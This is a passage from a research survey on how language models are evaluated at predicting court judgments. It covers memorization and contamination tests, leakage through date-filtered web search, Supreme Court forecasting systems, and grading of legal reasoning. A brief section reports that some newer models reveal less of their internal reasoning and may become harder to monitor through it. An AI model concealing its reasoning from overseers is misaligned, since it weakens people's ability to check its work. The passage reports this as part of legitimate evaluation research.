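|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 88.7% | 85.5% | 83.5% | 74.4% |
| pplx-decider (Perplexity) | 90.1% | 89.4% | 87.7% | 71.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 78.6% | 76.6% | 77.6% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 70.7% | 67.5% | 68.2% | 34.7% |

Given only the citation, the two strongest models picked the right holding 71% and 74% of the time. OpenAI's models did so between 35% and 53% of the time, still well above chance. Yet replacing the names and citations lowered the ten models' scores by only 0.5 to 5.7 points.

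Both results can be true because a model may have two ways to reach the same answer. Gemini answered 302 of the 406 questions correctly from the citation alone and 339 correctly from the passage without the citation. Those counts total 641, which is 235 more than the number of questions, so Gemini must have answered at least 235 questions correctly both ways. Removing the citation does not lower its score on those questions, because the passage is enough.

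Some of the 302 may be good guesses. If a citation names a telephone company, even a model that has never seen the case could sensibly choose a holding about telephone rates. Demir also points out that these tests can show whether a model's answers depend on recognising the case, but not whether it saw a passage in training.

Memory can matter far more in judgment prediction than in CaseHOLD, where the passage usually makes the answer fairly clear. Suppose a model remembers the outcome in a share m of cases and predicts correctly from the documents in a share a of the others. Its accuracy is then

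m + (1 − m) × a.

If a model has memorized a share m of the outcomes and would otherwise predict them with accuracy a, memorization raises its accuracy by m × (1 − a). Memorizing 30% of outcomes adds 4.5 percentage points if the model would otherwise be right 85% of the time, and 13.5 points if it would otherwise be right 55% of the time. GPT-4o was right on about half of the Chinese civil claims when given only the evidence, so a high score on a task that hard is a reason to check for contamination.

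A tester can adapt the citation test by giving the model only "Arki v. Hungary, application no. 10755/14" and asking whether the Court found a violation. The model could guess from the country, so the tester should also ask about invented applicants against Hungary. If the model is right about real cases much more often than such guesses would be, it has probably memorized those cases.

*Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) uses a related method to test whether a model recognises the wording of SARA, a US tax-law benchmark. The model has to pick the option that matches the benchmark's text. Because models tend to favour certain answer positions, the researchers repeat the quiz with the correct option in other positions. A high score suggests that SARA was in the training data, but not that the model uses it to answer the tax questions. The researchers therefore wrote new test cases modelled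 on SARA.

### Changing a fact that decides the case

The tests with names and citations leave the right answer unchanged, but a tester can also change a fact so that the right answer changes. Suppose a published judgment went against a buyer who reported defects 37 days after delivery, when the contract allowed 30. The tester changes 37 to 12 and nothing else. A model that works from the documents should now favour the buyer, unless the seller had another good defence, while one that repeats the published result will still favour the seller.

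A lawyer has to confirm that the change would reverse the result, because no court has ruled on the altered case. A model may also fail the test because it missed the changed number. To separate this from memory of the original judgment, the tester can make the same kind of change to cases decided after the model's release. If the model changes its answer in 80% of the new cases but only 50% of the old ones, memory probably explains part of the gap.

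A model may have memorised the original judgment even if it changes its answer every time a fact in the case is altered. The changes show only that the altered fact can outweigh the memorised judgment.

There seem to be no published figures for GPT models on this test. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) instead changes facts that should not matter, such as the defendant's sex, and checks whether the prediction stays the same.

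### A Supreme Court study that does not test memory

*Large-language memorization during the classification of United States Supreme Court Cases* (Ortega, Joshi and Borkowski, December 2025) may offer direct evidence on this question, judging by its title. The study compared four models on sorting 8,419 Supreme Court decisions by area of law, first into 15 broad categories and then into 279 narrow ones. The models were BERT, Meta's Llama 3, a model from DeepSeek and a version of BERT trained on legal texts.

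A fine-tuned DeepSeek model was the most accurate at sorting opinions into broad topic categories, at 82.4% against 79.3% for the older legal BERT. On the narrow categories, the two models were about level, at 62.0% and 62.4% respectively.

The results do not show that DeepSeek's model did better because of memory. It received up to 5,000 tokens of each opinion, while the BERT models worked with pieces of 512 tokens, so the extra text may explain the difference. The researchers did not test the models on cases from after the training cut-off, change any names or give a model only the citation. They also sometimes use "memory" to mean the amount of text a model can take in. The study included no GPT model and did not test predictions of who won, so it does not estimate how much memorised outcomes raise a GPT model's prediction scores.

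### Models that can search the web

A model with web search can find a judgment published after its training cut-off. Researchers who test such a model on past cases often restrict the search to pages dated before the decision, but search engines do not reliably exclude later pages.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested Google's date filter on 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. They set the filter to the day each question opened. Google still returned at least one page with major later information for 71% of the questions, and at least one page that gave the answer for 41%. DuckDuckGo did worse, at 81% and 55%. A language model rated the pages, and its ratings matched those of people in 76% of a sample.

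The researchers then measured the effect on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, using the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the forecast probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − y)².

Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. On 93 questions from 2025, after the model's cut-off, the model scored 0.24 both without any pages and with pages free of later information. With the pages that leaked the most, it scored 0.11. The search had found the answer to each of these 93 questions, so the gain from leaked information would be smaller across all questions.

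The later information arrived in several ways. Some site owners had updated old pages, and some pages carried a false date. A 2016 article about North Korean missiles had a list of related stories that mentioned a launch in 2023. A law firm's 2023 article about a pending appeal could likewise reveal the ruling through a link to the firm's newer article. Even an old, unchanged page can be a clue, because search engines use current knowledge to rank it. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 and found the city's virology institute near the top, although it became widely known only during the pandemic.

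Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, included 100 US Supreme Court cases in a test of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B. The model had to predict whether the petitioner would win, using only information that was public at a date between the oral argument and the decision. They split the model's reasons into individual claims, checked when each became public and estimated how much each influenced the forecast.

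| Method | Brier score | Share of the influence that came from later information |
|---|---|---|
| Told to use only earlier information | 0.185 | 11.7% |
| Search with a date filter | 0.165 | 32.5% |
| Search, with later claims found and removed | 0.182 | 5.9% |

Search with a date filter nearly tripled the share of later information but improved the forecasts only slightly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model hardly needed later information, since Supreme Court decisions rest mostly on older precedents and statutes. But they checked only the reasons the model wrote down. A model that had memorised the outcome could support the right answer using only old precedents, and every claim would pass the date check. The small effect is therefore weak evidence that the model had not memorised the outcomes.

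El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a fixed collection of pages saved before the event. This keeps later pages out of the search, but it does not remove anything from the model's training data, so the case must also be newer than the model. Recording predictions while a case is still pending, as some researchers have done for the US Supreme Court, avoids both problems.

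## Forecasting US Supreme Court cases before they are decided

The US Supreme Court is one of the few courts where researchers can test a forecast on the same documents that a lawyer would have before the ruling. The petitioner, usually a party that lost in a lower court, asks the Court to review the decision. If the justices agree, both sides file written arguments called briefs, and outside groups often file their own. The justices then question the lawyers at a hearing called the oral argument. The Court publishes the briefs and a transcript of the hearing before it rules.

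Nine justices vote on a case, and the ruling usually shows who voted which way. Researchers reduce each vote to "reverse", a vote for the petitioner, or "affirm", a vote to let the lower court's decision stand. The Court's annual term runs from October to around the end of June. The National Constitution Center's *A busy term for the Supreme Court heads towards a historic conclusion* (2026) counts 58 cases argued in the 2025 term, between 6 October 2025 and 29 April 2026.

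Many people also forecast these cases, which gives researchers a measure of human accuracy to compare with the models'. Josh Blackman, a law professor, launched FantasySCOTUS in 2009, an online league whose players predict the rulings. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito*, Blackman writes that the best players got up to 85% of cases right.

Supreme Court cases are harder to predict than most. Stiglitz (2026) points out in *The Predictable Court* that the Court tends to take disputes in which valid legal arguments conflict, and that it often makes law rather than applying it. Justices may also change their votes in response to one another. Researchers have little data to train on because the Court has issued only about 1,000 decisions since 2010.

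### Rules that need no reading

The justices choose their cases and seldom take one just to confirm a ruling they think is correct, so they usually reverse. In ABA Journal's *Computer model uses SCOTUS arguments to predict outcomes*, the Supreme Court reporter Adam Liptak thinks two rules are enough to be right 70% of the time. The first is that the petitioner wins about two-thirds of cases, and the second is that the side that gets more questions at the hearing usually loses.

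In the 2024 term, the Court reversed in 41 of the 56 cases that Stiglitz studied. Anyone who always predicted reversal would have been right on 73% of cases and 65% of votes.

The best-known early forecasts come from a contest over the 2002 term. As Epstein (2004), in *Forecasting Supreme Court Decisions*, describes it, two political scientists built a statistical model and two legal academics turned to experts. The model used six facts about each case:

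- the lower court it came from
- the area of law
- the type of petitioner
- the type of respondent (the opposing party)
- whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative
- whether the petitioner claimed that something was unconstitutional

The experts were 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers, who predicted only cases in their own fields, before the hearing. Ruger and colleagues, who ran the contest, reported in 2004 that the model had predicted 75% of cases correctly and the experts 59%. The experts' figure is an average over individual predictions, and it rose to 66% when the researchers used the majority prediction of the experts on each case. On the justices' individual votes, the model and the experts were about equally accurate, at 67% and 68% respectively.

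Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, extended the test to cover 1816 to 2015. They used a random forest, a program that combines the answers of many decision trees, and predicted each term's decisions using only earlier terms. The model correctly predicted 70.2% of case outcomes and 71.9% of justices' votes.

Stiglitz rebuilt both programs and ran them on the 2024 term.

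| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts reversal | 65% | 73% |
| Ruger and colleagues' model, rebuilt | 68% | 72% |
| Katz and colleagues' program, rebuilt | 68% | 75% |
| The same program, using only what was known at the hearing | 68% | 73% |
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| FantasySCOTUS players together | 81% | 76% |

When predicting case outcomes, the older programs did no better than the simple rule if they used only information available at the hearing. The original Katz program also used the date of the decision, which nobody knows in advance.

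### Nine GPT-2 models as nine justices

Hamilton (2023), in *Blind Judgement*, simulated the Court of 2010 to 2016 with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Hamilton first trained one copy of the model on the Court's unanimous cases, then trained nine more, each on the opinions of a single justice. For each test case, each of the nine received the area of law and a short description of the dispute, and generated an opinion and a decision. The majority decision was the prediction.

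The system correctly predicted 60% of 96 cases. Accuracy for individual justices ranged from 50% for Antonin Scalia, no better than chance, to 65% for Samuel Alito. A single GPT-2 model trained on majority opinions scored 54%, so using nine models helped a little. The opinions that the models generated cited precedents that do not exist.

The 60% score doesn't measure forecasting, because Hamilton had GPT-3 shorten case descriptions from the syllabus, a summary the Court publishes with its ruling, and their wording could hint at the result. The training opinions also came from the same years as the test cases. Even with these advantages, the system scored below the two-thirds of cases that petitioners usually win, although the test set had a more even mix of outcomes than the Court's normal caseload.

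### Learning how each justice votes

Stiglitz's model also predicts one justice at a time, but from documents that existed before the ruling. Its base is Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, not a GPT model. The system works in four steps:

1. Stiglitz collects the lower court's decision, the briefs and the hearing transcript for each case.
2. Large language models extract the main features, such as what would follow from adopting one legal rule over another. The features also include how often each justice questioned each side and who interrupted whom.
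3. Llama, fine-tuned on past votes, reads these features and returns the probability that a particular justice will vote to reverse.
4. Software simulates the case 10,000 times, drawing nine votes each time from the nine probabilities. The share of simulations with a majority for reversal is the forecast for the case.

The simulation has to allow for justices who tend to vote together. Suppose each of the nine has a 60% chance of voting to reverse. If they vote independently, the Court reverses 73% of the time, because a majority can still reverse when a few justices vote to affirm. If they always vote the same way, it reverses 60% of the time. Stiglitz used earlier cases to estimate how strongly the justices' votes are linked.

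Stiglitz tested the model on the 2024 term after it was trained on the 2010 to 2023 terms. Many researchers instead randomly split cases into training and test sets. But cases in the same term share influences, such as the government's attitude to the Court, so a model trained on half of the 2024 cases would have learned something about the other half.

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, before the term began, so the base model cannot have memorised the outcomes. But if the training data for the models that extracted the features ran into 2025, it may have included the outcomes, which could have influenced how those models described what was at stake in each case. Repeating the extraction with a model whose training ended before October 2024 would show whether this made a difference.

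The model correctly predicted 46 of the 56 cases. The Court affirmed in 15 cases, but the model predicted "affirm" in only nine, seven of them correctly. It correctly predicted one of the six cases in which the Court affirmed unanimously. Stiglitz thinks the model falls back on reversal, the more common result, when the documents only weakly indicate the outcome.

Accuracy also varied by justice and by subject. The model correctly predicted 86% of the votes of Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, the two most liberal justices, and 67% of Alito's. It was right on 6 of 10 criminal procedure cases and 11 of 12 cases about the powers of courts, but these groups are too small for firm conclusions. According to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings*, Sotomayor told an audience at the University of Alabama that AI forecasts show "we're way too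 predictable". Stiglitz warns against relying too heavily on forecasts.

### Fewer correct votes but more correct cases

The FantasySCOTUS players correctly predicted about 80% of votes in the 2024 term, against 74% for Stiglitz's model. But the model correctly predicted the outcomes of more cases, 82% against 76%. This is possible because five votes are enough to decide a case, so a wrong vote prediction makes the predicted outcome wrong only if it changes which side has the majority.

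Suppose the Court reverses one case 9–0 and another 5–4. Forecaster A predicts a 5–4 reversal in the unanimous case, getting four justices wrong, and a 7–2 reversal in the close case, getting two wrong. A is right on 12 of 18 votes (67%) and on both outcomes. Forecaster B gets every vote right in the unanimous case but one wrong in the close case, and so predicts a 5–4 vote to affirm. B is right on 17 of 18 votes (94%) but on only one outcome.

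Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, also distinguishes between predicting votes and predicting case outcomes when forecasting from oral argument. A method can predict most votes correctly and still get the outcome wrong if it mispredicts the justices who decide the majority.

In the unanimous cases of the 2024 term, Stiglitz's model correctly predicted 75% of the votes and 87% of the case outcomes. Case accuracy is more useful to a company waiting to hear whether a regulation will stand. A lawyer preparing for the hearing needs accurate vote predictions to see which justices are undecided.

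The players also had more information. They could read press commentary and wait until shortly before the ruling to predict the outcome, whereas the model made its forecast from the case file as it stood at the end of the hearing.

### How much 56 cases can prove

A score from so few cases is uncertain. If a forecaster is right in a share p of n cases, the approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

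For Stiglitz's model this gives

0.82 ± 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 56) = 0.82 ± 0.10,

or roughly 72% to 92%. Both the players' 76% and the 73% from always predicting reversal lie inside that range. Narrowing it to three points on either side would take about 630 cases, or eleven terms, and by then the Court would have new members.

Stiglitz breaks down 54 of the cases that both the model and the players forecast by the size of the majority. The percentages work out to 44 correct forecasts for the model and 42 for the players. The model's lead of two comes entirely from one case that the Court decided 8–1 and one that it decided 7–2.

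The model and the simple rule made the same prediction in 47 cases and differed in the nine where the model predicted "affirm". The model was right in seven of those nine and the rule in two. A fair coin would be right in at least seven of nine cases about 9% of the time, so the evidence favours the model but does not rule out luck. Stiglitz also urges caution because the sample is small. The model's lead over the rule on individual votes, nine percentage points over 501 votes, is stronger evidence. However, the votes in a single case are not independent tests, because the justices influence one another and respond to the same arguments.

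Data from a second term would help more than further analysis of the first. Stiglitz has been posting forecasts for 2025-term cases on a public website before the Court decides them.

Blackman writes that interest in FantasySCOTUS has faded, so future crowds may be easier for a model to beat. The human baseline is also disputed in forecasting more generally. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people who have excellent forecasting records, on questions from many fields. Good Judgment, a company that employs such forecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from July 2024 and come from people who worked largely alone. The FantasySCOTUS figures at least come from the same term as the model's.

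### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

A lawyer deciding whether to settle needs to know how likely a win is. Stiglitz therefore checked the model's calibration, which earlier Supreme Court studies had not reported. With the votes sorted into ten groups by predicted probability of reversal, the expected calibration error was 5.8 percentage points.

The model's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.17 for votes and 0.16 for cases. Stiglitz compares the first figure with 0.35, the score of a forecaster who is always 100% sure of reversal. That baseline is easy to beat because the Brier score gives a large penalty to confident forecasts that turn out wrong. A forecaster who gave every vote the average chance of reversal, 65%, would score 0.23, and one who gave every case a 73% chance would score 0.20. The model also beats these baselines, but by less.

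Calibration is harder to judge for cases because there were only 56, so Stiglitz could use three groups instead of ten. The average gap was 9 points. The Qwen model that Zhang and colleagues tested had Brier scores between 0.165 and 0.185 on a different set of Supreme Court cases, close to Stiglitz's 0.16, but some of those outcomes may have been in its training data.

Forecasts made before the hearing are likely to be less accurate because they can't use the hearing transcripts. Stiglitz trained an otherwise identical model without the transcripts for comparison. Adding them raised accuracy by more than ten points for Jackson and Sotomayor but made almost no difference for Alito, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett.

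### Asking a general model

Researchers can also give the case to a general model without further training. Stiglitz cites a 2026 benchmark by Haim and colleagues, *LLMs as Court SuperForecasters?*, in which several models, given only prompts, correctly predicted between 76% and 82% of cases in the 2023 term. That was slightly below the human crowd's accuracy that year.

The top score matches that of Stiglitz's trained model, but contamination is a bigger risk here. The Court issued its last opinions of the 2023 term on 1 July 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court set to release 35 rulings by July* (2026). A model with a later training cut-off could have learned every result, while a model like GPT-4o, whose stated cut-off is October 2023, could have learned almost none. Comparing models with different cut-offs, as Ovcharov did, would test for this. However, the Court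 often decides its most divisive cases last, so earlier and later cases also differ in difficulty.

*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) largely avoided this problem. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4 on every argued case of the 2025 term. All four models were released before the first hearing, so their original training data cannot contain the rulings, but a model that could search the web might still have found them.

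The models predicted some aspects of the rulings surprisingly well, but Stillwell and Harrington conclude that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the accuracy in predicting votes came from the justices' ordinary political alignment. The Court has six conservative and three liberal justices, and a model can learn from old cases that the members of each group often vote together.

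An invented example shows how far this alone can go. Suppose the Court decides ten cases. Four split 6–3 along political lines, with the conservatives winning. The other six are unanimous, three for the side that the conservatives would be expected to favour and three for the other side. A program that predicts a 6–3 conservative win every time gets the following results:

| Type of case | Number | Correct votes in each | Total correct votes |
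|---|---|---|---|
| 6–3, conservatives win | 4 | 9 | 36 |
| 9–0, for the side conservatives usually favour | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 9–0, for the other side | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The program gets 63 of 90 votes (70%) and 7 of 10 cases right without analysing any of the cases. A model that scored 75% on votes would be only five percentage points better. Researchers should therefore report how a fixed line-up scores on the same cases and how often the model predicts the exact line-up.

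The four models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow, often technical grounds. This is probably because news coverage and commentary, which make up much of what a model learns about the Court, concentrate on the cases that divide it. But unanimous decisions are common. In the 2024 term, 23 of the 54 cases in Stiglitz's breakdown ended 9–0 and only 9 ended 6–3. One of the unanimous cases, Royal Canin v. Wullschleger, raised a potentially political question, but the justices decided it on the question of federal court jurisdiction.

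Stiglitz's trained model therefore tends to predict reversal too often, while the four general models tend to predict conflict too often. Adding the share of unanimous rulings to the prompt might partly correct the general models' error, but a model would still have to identify which cases the Court could resolve on technical grounds.

Any test of this kind has to wait about nine months for the Court to finish a term, and GPT-5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model.

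### Forecasts published while the cases were pending

The safest protection against hindsight is to publish the forecast before the ruling. The Economist has done this with SCOTUSbot, an AI tool that imitates each justice based on votes, speeches and writings. Its article *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* (28 May 2026) describes two earlier versions as "reasonably accurate" and gives forecasts for three pending cases.

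| Case | SCOTUSbot's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trump v. Cook, on removing a Federal Reserve governor | Trump loses, 7–2 or 6–3 | Trump lost |
| Trump v. Barbara, on birthright citizenship | Trump loses, 8–1 | Trump lost |
| Trump v. Slaughter, on dismissing a trade commissioner | Trump wins | Trump won |

News from the States reports the results in Cook and Barbara, and Harvard Law School's *Evaluating Supreme Court's 2025-26 term* (2026) reports the result in Slaughter. The bot picked the right winner in all three cases. Always predicting a win for the party that brought the case to the Court, which was Trump each time, would have been right once.

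Three cases are very few, since a forecaster who is right 75% of the time would get all three right 42% of the time. The justices had also sounded sceptical of Trump's position at the hearings in Cook and Barbara, so human observers expected the same results.

Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* (2025) invited the public to compete with the bot in forecasting the term's main cases. The challenge closed on 1 July 2026. There seems to be no published final score for the bot or its human opponents, and these three forecasts are not enough to tell which side won.

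Another pre-decision test covered only one case, which observers misread. In Chatrie v. United States, police had used a "geofence" warrant to obtain Google's location data for devices near a bank robbery, and the data helped convict Okello Chatrie. Fourteen of the lower court's 15 judges had voted to uphold the conviction. According to Feldman, the Associated Press reported after the hearing that the Supreme Court seemed inclined to allow such warrants.

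The National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* tested three commercial products: Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, LexisNexis's Protégé, and Harvey. Each received the same petition, main briefs from both sides, one volume of the case record and the hearing transcript. One prompt asked each product to predict every justice's vote, draft an opinion and state its confidence. The article appeared on 17 June 2026, before the ruling, and does not identify the language models behind the products.

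All three products predicted that the Court would reverse, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. Their predictions differed only on the votes of Brett Kavanaugh and Barrett. The Court then held, by 6–3, that obtaining the location records was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which was the main point Chatrie needed to win. The products predicted the direction of the ruling better than the press did, though none predicted six votes.

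The writers ran each product only once, so another run might have given a different answer, and they stress that one case cannot prove reliability. All three products predicted reversal, and a rule that always predicts reversal would have given the same answer without using any documents.

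## Whether the model's reasons support its predictions

A lawyer who has only a predicted outcome cannot tell which argument to put first in the brief, and a client who is given a 70% chance of winning cannot tell whether one more witness would help. Judges justify a decision by applying the law to the facts they have found, and the losing party needs those reasons to decide whether to appeal. A GPT model will also write reasons on request, but they are useful only if they are legally sound and the prediction depends on them.

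### Internal reasoning, summary and written assessment

Recent GPT models work through a problem before they answer. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*, describes the usual method as a scratchpad in which models write ideas down in English. OpenAI charges customers for this reasoning but shows them only a summary, and only if they ask for it. A lawyer normally reads only the written assessment in the answer.

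In Raina and colleagues' test of GPT-5.4, the model used an average of 1,709 to 3,550 tokens of internal reasoning per case, depending on the prompt, and 963 to 1,341 tokens for the visible answer. The summary of its reasoning came back empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases under the three prompts. A software fault may be part of the cause. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, JD42 reported that one summary setting returned nothing, and a reply confirmed this for GPT-5.4. The fault alone would not explain why the share of empty summaries differed so much between prompts.

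Raina and colleagues scored only the written assessment and likened the hidden part to a student's notes in an exam. Their scores therefore measure the quality of the written argument, which may differ from how the model reached its prediction.

Newer models may show even less of their reasoning. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reports that a technique in GPT-6 Astra improved its performance but made less of its thinking visible. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable.

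### GPT-5.4 on freedom of expression

Raina and colleagues collected 30 Strasbourg judgments under Article 10 of the Convention, which protects freedom of expression, and based their results on 22 of them. The Court decides such cases in four steps:

1. Did the state interfere with the applicant's freedom of expression?
2. Did the interference have a basis in national law?
3. Did it pursue a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime?
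4. Was it necessary in a democratic society, which includes being proportionate to that aim?

GPT-5.4 received the facts and relevant national law as the judgment presents them, averaging 4,993 words, and the application numbers of the precedents the Court had cited. It had to write an assessment of up to 1,000 words and predict whether the Court had found a violation.

The plain prompt gave no method. The expert prompt set out the four steps in the words of a legal expert. For the guide prompt, GPT-5.4 first read the Court's official guide to Article 10, derived its own list of steps from it, and then applied them to the case.

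Three senior law students with training in Strasbourg law rated the answers, with the Court's own reasoning for reference. They scored each step from 1 to 5 for how comprehensive it was, or 0 if it was missing. GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also graded the answers in the same way.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness, students | Comprehensiveness, model graders |
|---|---|---|---|
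| Plain | 0.82 | 3.95 | 3.61 |
| Expert | 0.77 | 4.45 | 4.13 |
| Guide | 0.77 | 4.22 | 4.00 |
| Always "violation" | 0.77 | – | – |

The Court found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases, so always predicting a violation would have been right 17 times. The plain prompt got 18 cases right, and the other two prompts got 17. The expert prompt gave the fullest reasoning according to both students and graders, but it did not improve the predictions.

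Even with the plain prompt, the students found 96% of the steps of the four-step test in GPT-5.4's answers. The model left out lawfulness most often, in about 10% of those answers.

The last step of the expert prompt, as printed in the paper, also reverses the law. It instructs the model to predict a violation if the interference was necessary and no violation if it was not. The error may be only in the appendix. If GPT-5.4 received the same wording, it must often have failed to follow it, since following it would have reversed many predictions. The error could still have caused one or two wrong predictions with the expert prompt, enough to change the ranking on accuracy.

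### An example of thin analysis

In Tergek v. Türkiye, a prison withheld internet printouts that a prisoner's family had mailed to him. He said he needed them for physiotherapy exercises and a course in real-estate management. The Court found no violation in April 2025, but GPT-5.4 predicted one with all three prompts.

With the expert prompt, the model wrote that the facts "strongly" supported a finding that the interference was unlawful. The instructions required it to stop there and predict a violation, but it went on to the remaining steps. Raina and colleagues criticise the wording as vague, since the Court always reaches a firm conclusion on lawfulness. They also acknowledge that the Court relied on the parties' agreement about lawfulness, which the model's input did not include.

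The deciding issue was necessity. The Court accepted that checking large numbers of printouts would overwhelm prison staff and that nobody vets printouts before release the way publishers vet books. Raina and colleagues conclude that the model missed the Court's tacit understanding that a prison needs a workable system. But much of the Court's argument was in the model's input. Paragraph 23 of the facts quotes a ruling by Türkiye's Constitutional Court that inspecting photocopies would place an unreasonable burden on prisons. The Strasbourg Court relied on that paragraph, but GPT-5.4 did not cite it in any of its three assessments.

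The assessments also misuse a precedent. The Court cited Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom to support the point that a general rule can be more practical than case-by-case examination. With the plain and guide prompts, GPT-5.4 cited the same case to argue that authorities must examine material individually. The case is real, so a check for fabricated citations would miss this error, and a lawyer would have to read the case to find it.

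Across all the cases, GPT-5.4 tended to give vague conclusions, rely too heavily on national rulings that higher courts had sometimes overturned, and weigh the competing interests superficially. It cited about 21 paragraphs of the facts per case, all of which existed, compared with the Court's 13.

### Whether better reasons go with better predictions

Raina and colleagues compared the students' comprehensiveness scores with the accuracy of the predictions across 60 answers. Answers with correct predictions averaged 4.27 and those with wrong predictions averaged 4.20. The correlation was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They conclude that accuracy is a poor measure of legal reasoning. A model can be accurate by favouring the usual outcome, and its tendency to predict violations would be most harmful in the minority of cases where a restriction was justified.

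A wrong prediction can also come with sound reasons, because judges disagree about close cases. In Tergek, GPT-5.4 argued that the prison had not examined the contents of the first letter, and a Turkish judge had upheld the prisoner's complaint about that letter for the same reason. But anyone can excuse a wrong prediction afterwards by calling the case close. A fairer test would pick out the close cases in advance, for instance those with dissenting opinions, and have lawyers rate the model's reasons without knowing the result.

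The correlation is imprecise. With 60 answers, the approximate 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.33, and the uncertainty is greater than that because the answers come from only 22 cases. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a score based on 60 reasoning patterns in human forecasters' explanations correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts. The Strasbourg data cannot rule out a weak correlation of that size.

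*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* found a much clearer link between models' reasoning and their predictions in Korean civil and administrative cases. It breaks each judgment into a tree in which larger issues depend on smaller ones. For example, whether an insurer must pay depends partly on whether a death was an accident, which depends partly on whether it had an external cause. When a model missed the smaller issues or decided them wrongly, it was much more often wrong on the larger issue above them. The Strasbourg results may differ because the fourth step of Article 10 requires judges to weigh competing interests, whereas the Korean study excluded judgments that depended on a judge's discretion.

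The task in Raina and colleagues' study is also very different from forecasting a judgment. The facts come from the judgment itself, and GPT-5.4 received the Court's own list of precedents, so it did not have to find the relevant law. Some of the decisions may also have been in its training data. The study covers one article of the Convention and one model.

### How far model graders agree with lawyers

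Experts are expensive, so many researchers use model graders to score reasons. The Strasbourg students were a hard standard to match because their scores varied. They agreed on whether a step was present in 229 of 240 judgments, and their comprehensiveness scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time. But most scores were 4 or 5, so two scores would often have been close by chance. Krippendorff's α, which corrects for this, was 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

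The model graders agreed with one another more on comprehensiveness, with an α of 0.41. Their scores correlated weakly with the students' average score, from 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that the graders share a scoring pattern of their own and cannot replace people.

Part of the weak correlation probably comes from the students. If α measures how reliable one student's score is, the reliability of an average of three is

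3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23,

and even a perfect grader could be expected to reach a correlation of only √0.23, or about 0.48. On that scale, GPT-5.5's 0.33 is less poor than it looks. The study therefore shows that overall ratings from 1 to 5 are a weak tool, whoever gives them.

More specific questions produce better agreement. In the Korean study, two groups of lawyers marked whether an answer covered each issue in the tree and decided it correctly. For an answer to a case with N issues, the score out of 10 is

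5 (if the final order is right) + 2 × (issues covered / N) + 3 × (issues covered and correct / N).

An answer that covers three of four issues, gets two right and predicts the wrong order scores 3: 1.5 for the issues covered, 1.5 for the issues it got right and 0 for the order. Agreement among the lawyers who graded answers was α = 0.87, and agreement between them and the GPT and Gemini graders was 0.62 to 0.74. Half of the points depend on the final order, which leaves little room for disagreement and may raise these figures. The GPT and Gemini graders were more lenient than the lawyers and sometimes accepted a similar but legally different concept. GPT-4.1 scored highest of the 12 models tested, with 5.71.

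Other studies differ on how well language models grade legal reasoning. In *AppellateGen* (2026), a model's scores for the reasoning in 50 appeal cases correlated with those of four legal experts at 0.45 to 0.77. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked answers that language models had written for a Polish legal examination. Its marks for style were similar to the human examiners', but it overlooked many of the legal and logical weaknesses they found.

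### Choosing the next step of an argument

A multiple-choice test needs no grader. *LAR-ECHR* (Chlapanis, Galanis and Androutsopoulos, 2024) builds one from 191 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The model receives a summary of the facts and three consecutive statements from the argument, then picks the next statement from four options. The correct option is the first statement in which the Court applies the law to the case after setting out the parties' arguments. Software takes the wrong options from other cases, choosing statements that are similar to the correct one but not near-copies.

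GPT-4o answered 75.8% of 300 questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling LLMs for Legal Reasoning* (Yu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) later used 200 questions of this kind.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.60% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 86.24% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 81.73% |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 66.50% |

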